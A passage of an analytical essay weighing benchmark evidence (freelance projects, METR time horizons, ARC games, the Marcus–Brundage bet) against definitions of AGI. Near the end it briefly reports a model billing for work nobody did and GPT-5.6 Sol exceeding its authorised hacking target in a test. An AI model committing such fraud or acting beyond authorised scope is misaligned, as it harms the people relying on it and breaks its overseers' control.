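| Expressed empathy | 1.22 | 2.16 |
| Rigour of diagnosis | 2.54 | 3.14 |
| Suitability of treatment | 2.96 | 3.48 |

The experts gathered information more efficiently but expressed less empathy. The models' diagnoses seemed more rigorous, even though people did much better on the objective measures. This may be because models write out their reasoning at length, which looks thorough whether or not the conclusion is right. The patients were simulated, and the study by Bean and colleagues gives good reason to doubt that such results carry over to real patients.

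### Freelance projects

Paid work is a better test of breadth than forecasting or medicine, because clients want many different things. For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought finished projects from experienced freelancers, including architectural drawings, product designs, video games and data analysis. Each of the 240 projects includes a brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

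A model receives the brief and the files and must produce the whole result. Three evaluators then compare it with the professional's version and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Evaluators judge each project as a whole because preliminary tests with detailed checklists showed that a model could satisfy every item and still produce something no client would pay for, especially in design.

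In October 2025 the best agent was Manus, with an automation rate of 2.5%, or about six projects. It completed mostly cheap ones, worth only 1.2% of the total price. Rates have risen steeply since. Anthropic announced its latest model on 9 November 2026 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, and its product page for Claude Fable 5.2 gives these results:

| Model | Automation rate |
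|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The best completion rate on the freelance projects rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months. More than half of that rise came with a single release, and the other leading models still complete about a fifth of the projects. GPT-6 Astra plays unfamiliar games almost perfectly, so skill at those games evidently isn't enough for freelance work.

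The best model still fails on almost 59% of the projects. In 2025 the agents did well at editing audio, making logos, writing reports and coding interactive charts. They did badly at architecture, video games and websites, where someone has to look at the result, try it out and fix what is wrong. About 46% of all their work was poor quality and 36% was incomplete. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes, and a house looked different from one picture to the next.

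Most projects that fail today are probably still visual or interactive ones, although the mistakes must be less crude. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as its best model for designing objects, 3D worlds and animations, so some of the recent gain may have come from such work.

The human standard is one professional's work, which passes by definition. A second freelancer given the same brief would sometimes fall short of it, so a fair human score would be below 100%, though nobody has measured it. However, a client who gave Fable 5.2 ten projects could expect about four good results without knowing which four. Evaluators needed 11 minutes to judge each project, even with the professional's version for comparison.

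The briefs also came from freelancers who had already finished the job, so they contained everything needed to do it. Real clients often don't know what they want until they see a draft. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require talking to the client or working in a team, and they acknowledge that a model could score 100% and still be worse than people at such work.

### METR's time horizons

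METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI, measures how long a task a model can complete. It first pays skilled programmers, machine learning engineers and security specialists to do each task and records how long they take. Then it fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, which we can write as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the time people need and b is how sharply the model's performance drops as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is h, because the chance of success is 50% when t equals h. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance at a half-hour task and a 20% chance at an eight-hour one.

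The horizon measures difficulty by how long tasks take people, and models usually finish them much faster. It is a poor guide to whether a model will succeed at a particular task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

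The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's original chart showed horizons doubling every four months. In November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer. It found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

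ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, points out that METR averages the times of only the successful human attempts. Accounting for failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%, because the tasks must have been harder than the successful times suggest. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon.

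However, equal proportional increases in time horizon don't always mean equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute tasks were hardly easier for AI than 30-minute tasks. A model's horizon could therefore rise from three minutes to 30 with little improvement in the model, while rising from 30 minutes to five hours takes much more improvement.

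The people in METR's tests got the same instructions as the models and had never seen the project. METR compares them to new employees or freelancers, since someone who already knew the code would often be faster. The tasks are self-contained, with clear criteria that a program can check. In most jobs, people have to work out what would count as finished from old conversations and unwritten habits.

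### Time horizons outside software

METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from very different starting points. It expects horizons across all paid work to range over several orders of magnitude, so a model that can do a day's programming might manage only minutes of something else. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic checks scored it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the recent acceleration is concentrated in mathematics and programming, and warns that it may not extend to work that is harder to check.

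Data from inside the AI companies suggest that, even in the companies' own research, AI handles much shorter tasks than METR's chart implies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the task lengths that OpenAI and Google reported for their internal work with horizons extrapolated from the chart. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough, because METR hadn't measured the extrapolated horizons and the companies' tasks were of a different kind. But METR's own results on messy tasks show a gap in the same direction.

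METR's November report also includes tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America describes two of them. In one, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In the other, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers didn't consider any of the designs useful.

METR rated the best models "clearly below the bar" on the design task a year ago and now rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Matt Putz, who co-wrote the report, expects trends on work like this to remain hard to establish. An expert has to read each design, and experts can disagree about whether an idea is good.

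## What the evidence shows under different definitions of AGI

Whether results like these amount to AGI depends mostly on the definition. The best models of late 2026 probably meet the loosest definitions, which require broad competence at about the level of an ordinary adult. They don't yet meet OpenAI's definition, which requires better-than-human performance at most paid work. For several definitions in between, the measurements needed to decide are missing.

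### The claims of September 2026

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might come to see the model as the arrival of AGI. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* quotes him as saying "For me personally, I do think we're there". He was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, where he called AGI a "blurry thing" and thought the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold.

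Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived". He had already said so in March, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* Nvidia made the chips that trained Astra and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Huang may be right, but Nvidia's financial interest is a good reason to look for evidence from other sources.

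The AGI Society points out that neither man named a definition or a test. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accused Huang of attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to the Australian magazine Information Age.

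### Two questions that sort the definitions

Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI by two questions. Must the system be able to do the tasks already, or only to learn them? And does the range cover anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or only the important things humans can do? The best-known definitions fit roughly as follows:

| Range | Must do the tasks | Must be able to learn them |
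|---|---|---|
| Anything | Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence | Hassabis's account of general intelligence |
| Anything important | – | Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence |
| Anything humans can do | Well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues); DeepMind's levels | ARC Prize |
| Anything important that humans can do | OpenAI | – |

DeepMind's levels belong partly in the right-hand column as well, since they require both abilities.

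Goldfeder and colleagues reject nearly all of these definitions. They want a definition to be achievable, consistent in its use of "general", and measurable. The consistency complaint is only about the name, but measurability is a bigger problem, especially for definitions based on what a system can already do.

Whether a system counts as AGI also depends on whether the definition says "any" or "most". If AGI must be able to learn any human skill, a single skill that a system can't learn disqualifies it. If AGI must do most valuable work, a system can fail at thousands of tasks and still qualify, but someone has to decide how much each task counts.

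### Most economically valuable work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans ...". To show that a system meets this definition, researchers would need a representative sample of paid work, weighted by its value. The system would have to beat people at more than half of that sample, with little supervision.

The Remote Labor Index comes closest to such a sample, and the best model's work was acceptable on 41.3% of its freelance projects. To pass, a model only has to match one professional's work, which is a lower standard than outperforming people. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, up from 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Progress is fast, but neither result shows that AI outperforms people at most work.

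The charter's definition doesn't exclude physical work either. Suppose, for illustration, that physical work makes up 40% of paid work by value, and that a model can do none of it but outperforms people at 41% of the rest. The model then outperforms people at about 25% of all paid work. To exceed half, it would have to outperform them at more than 83% of the non-physical work.

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that "economically valuable" is a value judgement that depends on wages, laws and what a society chooses to reward. If nurses' pay doubled, for example, nursing would count for more, and a model could stop qualifying as AGI without changing. She thinks OpenAI's other definition, systems "generally smarter than humans", is no better, because it doesn't specify which humans or at what.

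Critics sometimes use economic statistics to argue that AGI hasn't arrived. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. The estimate is weak evidence about AI's abilities because it is a forecast, and because companies can take years to reorganise around a technology that already works.

*AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Huang used a different economic standard in March, an AI that can create a billion-dollar company. The evidence that AI can do this is poor so far. Leading models started 15 real businesses in November, and all of them lost money in their first three days. The standard is also an odd test of generality, because an AI could meet it with a single lucky product and almost no human has ever met it.

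### Any human skill, learned as efficiently

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Good evidence would come from teaching a system a wide variety of skills that are new to it and comparing its progress with that of human beginners.

Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is the best evidence of this kind. The recordings show that Astra invented a compact notation for each game's rules and used it to plan several moves ahead. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote small programs for individual games, such as a maze solver, and added to them as new dangers appeared. The human players had no such tools, so that test isn't a fair comparison with people, but it suggests that Astra worked out the rules rather than pressing the right keys by chance.

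The limits of the games are why ARC Prize doesn't call Astra AGI, but whether it qualifies also depends on what "efficiently" means. Astra needed fewer moves than the typical person, but its best run cost about $340 per game. ARC Prize estimates that a human player's brain uses about 0.07 cents' worth of electricity per game. The figures aren't directly comparable because Astra's price also covers chips, staff and profit, but these can hardly explain a roughly 500,000-fold difference.

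Joscha Bach also objects on grounds of efficiency. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would learn much better. This standard is more demanding than ARC Prize's, and people would fail it by definition.

LeCun's objection is harder to answer. At Davos in January, he said that AI systems can pass the bar exam and write code, yet there are no domestic robots and no "level-five" cars, which could drive themselves anywhere a person could (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). He has often said that teenagers, by contrast, learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Waymo's taxis carry passengers without a driver, but they took years to develop and still drive into closed freeway lanes. If "any skill" includes driving and housework, current systems clearly don't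 meet ARC Prize's definition.

If the definition of AGI covers only mental skills, the main dispute is about memory. A person who learns a skill usually still has it a month later, whereas a language model's parameters don't change when it learns something in a conversation. Brockman told Stratechery that it doesn't matter whether the memory is in the parameters or in a scratchpad of notes, as long as the system learns from its user and adapts. He seems right in principle, because the definition concerns what a system can learn, regardless of where it stores it.

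Notes help only if the model acts on them. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the same correct plan in its football notebook twice, nine years apart, but never carried it out. A better test would be whether a model with notes improves over a year in a job as much as a new employee does. METR's time horizons can't show this, because they compare models with people who are new to the project.

### A well-educated adult

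GPT-5 scored 57 in 2025 on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, where 100 would match a well-educated adult. Newer models would presumably do much better at on-the-spot reasoning and handling images.

The most important gap in the 2025 profile was storing new long-term memories, for which GPT-5 got no points. A model with full marks for everything else would score 90 and still not qualify as AGI. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 96.3% on a test of finding particular passages in inputs of roughly half a million to a million tokens (words or parts of words). This is closer to searching a long document than to remembering what happened last month, so whether Astra meets the definition may depend on the same dispute about notes.

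Hassabis sets a higher standard. At Davos he defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. Most well-educated adults would not meet this standard individually. In January he thought AI was "nowhere near" it and named several gaps, including learning from a few examples, learning continuously and planning. Astra's performance in the games suggests that the first gap has narrowed a lot since then.

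Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he was sure there are trivial things an eight-year-old can do that Astra can't. He is probably right, but most adults also fail at something a child can do. A few such failures would rule Astra out as AGI only under definitions that require a system to do everything, like Hassabis's.

### DeepMind's levels

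DeepMind's scale divides AGI into levels instead of setting a single threshold. Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT as "emerging" AGI, the lowest level, in 2023. By that rating, AGI at the lowest level has existed for more than three years.

A system must match the median skilled adult on most tasks to reach the next level, "competent". Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 may well have reached it. The best AI systems forecast about as well as professionals, and few mathematicians could match Astra on research-level problems. Forrester's headline, that AGI is here but "just barely competent", is a reasonable guess.

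Which of DeepMind's levels Astra has reached remains a guess, because most benchmarks don't measure how models rank against skilled people. Astra's score of 72.6% on a test of computer use is a share of the available points, whereas DeepMind's levels are percentiles of skilled people. Astra would be competent at using a computer if the median office worker scored 60% on the test, but not if the median were 90%. To find out Astra's level, researchers would have to give the same broad set of tasks to models and skilled adults, and they haven't agreed on what the set should contain.

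### The case that AGI is already here

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig have argued since 2023 that AGI arrived with language models. Agüera y Arcas told Musser, "We got AGI when we started to have language." On this view, later models made AI more capable, but it was already general. This differs mainly in emphasis from Morris and colleagues' "emerging" rating for ChatGPT.

Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego made a fuller case in the journal *Nature* early in 2026. Erika Johnson, who describes their essay for the university, explains that they first remove requirements no individual human meets. A general intelligence needn't be perfect or master every field. It needn't work like a human mind or be superhuman either. They then look for three tiers of evidence:

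- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert level:** olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They conclude that language models have reached the first two tiers and that few humans reach the third. They argue that if individual people have general intelligence, these models do too.

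The evidence for the lowest tier is weaker than it seems. In a 2025 experiment by other San Diego researchers, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they chose the real people. Since the machine outscored real people, the test must be measuring something besides human intelligence, such as what judges expect a person to sound like. Quattrociocchi and colleagues make a similar point about Eugene Goostman, an earlier chatbot that reportedly passed by exploiting superficial cues and gullible judges.

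They also object that Chen's group redefined AGI, which they say originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations. They add that current models lack lasting goals and rely on people to formulate tasks and correct mistakes. Agüera y Arcas, on the defenders' side, thinks the meaning has instead drifted upwards, towards superhuman ability. Both sides could be right, because the early definitions emphasised breadth and flexibility without setting a required level of ability.

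Astra has since weakened part of the critics' case by handling unfamiliar games without help, which shows some of the flexibility they said was missing. Their point about formulating tasks is stronger, because people still chose the task in almost every test where models have done well.

Chen and his colleagues give the example of Stephen Hawking, who could barely move but was obviously intelligent. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks intelligence requires the ability to move, but it doesn't answer LeCun, who thinks language models can't predict what will happen in the physical world when they act. Hawking could make such predictions, and could have explained, for example, how to load a dishwasher without breaking the plates.

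Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, has used Astra and told Musser that it does nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster. He also thinks it lacks a creative spark. The first remark counts against Astra being AGI only if AGI has to be superhuman, since a machine that could do *everything* Goertzel can would meet most definitions.

Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini programme, takes a middle position. The Decoder reports that he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years ago, but that in spring 2026 he thought they still couldn't learn from experience or make real breakthroughs. It has been harder to argue that breakthroughs are missing since September, when OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the famous question of whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. According to OpenAI,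 an unreleased model produced the proof, and Astra then put it into a form a computer could check and verified it. Hassabis might still object that someone else had posed the problem, because he thinks coming up with important conjectures is much harder than proving them.

### Ten tasks for the end of 2027

The most concrete attempt to settle the argument is a bet. In December 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed on ten tasks and said that success at eight would be strong evidence that AI had become general. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet that AI would manage it:

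| Standard | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters; do the same for a new novel; write accurate obituaries and short biographies; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most able people | Write a Pulitzer-standard book; write an Oscar-standard screenplay; make a Nobel-standard discovery; convert mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check |

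Brundage stands to lose $20,000 to charity and Marcus $2,000, so the odds suit Brundage only if he thinks AI has at least a 91% chance of succeeding. The tasks can't go to ten completely separate systems, but some tailoring is allowed, up to about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so the bet doesn't cover LeCun's robots.

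Only six of the tasks are at the level of ordinary adults or experts, so an AI that did all six perfectly would still need to do two from the hardest group to pass. Passing would therefore be good evidence of AGI under most definitions, but an AI could fail and still match any well-educated adult. Forrester similarly objects that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence.

According to the forum discussion *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote when Astra came out that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. That may partly reflect a lack of formal attempts. Astra's results on ARC's games are relevant to the video-game task, although those games are far smaller than commercial ones. The Navier–Stokes work is relevant to the last two tasks in the table, but one checked proof falls far short of the agreed standard for the last task, which is 20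 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

As the AGI Society notes, a different system produced the proof, so it isn't evidence of what Astra can do alone. The society also compared Astra with older proposals, from Turing's imitation game to holding down a human job, but for the imitation game it had to rely on results from earlier GPT models.

### From decision quality to AGI

People also argue about AGI from how well models make decisions. Some take a model's bankruptcies or absurd purchases as proof that it isn't AGI, and others take a run of excellent choices as proof that it is. How much either result should change our minds depends on how likely it was in each case:

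odds of AGI after the result = odds before × (chance of the result if the system is AGI / chance if it isn't)

Suppose we start at 50%, and AGI means matching competent people. With some invented figures:

| Result | Chance if AGI | Chance if not | New probability of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails where competent people also often fail | 50% | 60% | 45% |
| Fails where competent people almost never fail | 2% | 40% | 5% |
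| Succeeds where a simple rule also succeeds | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| Succeeds at something unfamiliar that nobody specified | 70% | 10% | 88% |

A poor decision is therefore strong evidence against AGI only if competent people do better at the same task, with similar information and tools. The bankruptcies in CEO-Bench don't meet this condition, because no people played it. In the football simulation, four of the six human beginners were permanently fired. Two finance professionals beat every model in a simulated lending company, but they may have known the simulator. The experiment on news sources is a fairer comparison, and people were better at holding back when there was little evidence. This result counts against the models tested, though they are now old.

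A model that sends invoices for work nobody did could still be AGI, although this looks like the strongest evidence against it because hardly any competent manager would do the same. Committing fraud doesn't make a person unintelligent, and the same may be true of a model. In an OpenAI test with very difficult or impossible hacking tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time when safeguards were off, and Astra never did. Yet the two models scored 60.9 and 61.2 on a broad index of ability, so models with similar general ability can differ greatly in how badly they behave. Fraud is an excellent reason not to give a model control of money, but a weaker reason to deny that it is AGI, unless the model couldn't tell that what it did was wrong.

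Good decisions are just as easy to overrate. The best manager in CEO-Bench was a fixed rule, so doing well on that benchmark does not require intelligence. Consistently choosing the gamble with the higher expected value is impressive, but the calculation is simple arithmetic. Forecasting is better evidence, although the organisers choose the questions in advance.

ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to the last row of the table, since each game was unfamiliar and the player had to discover the goal. Even there, the model didn't have to work out that it was playing a game and should try to win. A stronger test would give a model and several experienced managers the same struggling organisation, with no list of problems and no stated measure of success. After a year, independent experts would compare what they had done. OpenAI says that Astra is better than earlier models at asking a question when the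 answer could change the outcome, and at making sensible assumptions when it couldn't. Those skills would be useful in such a test, but Astra's launch results don't compare it with people on them.
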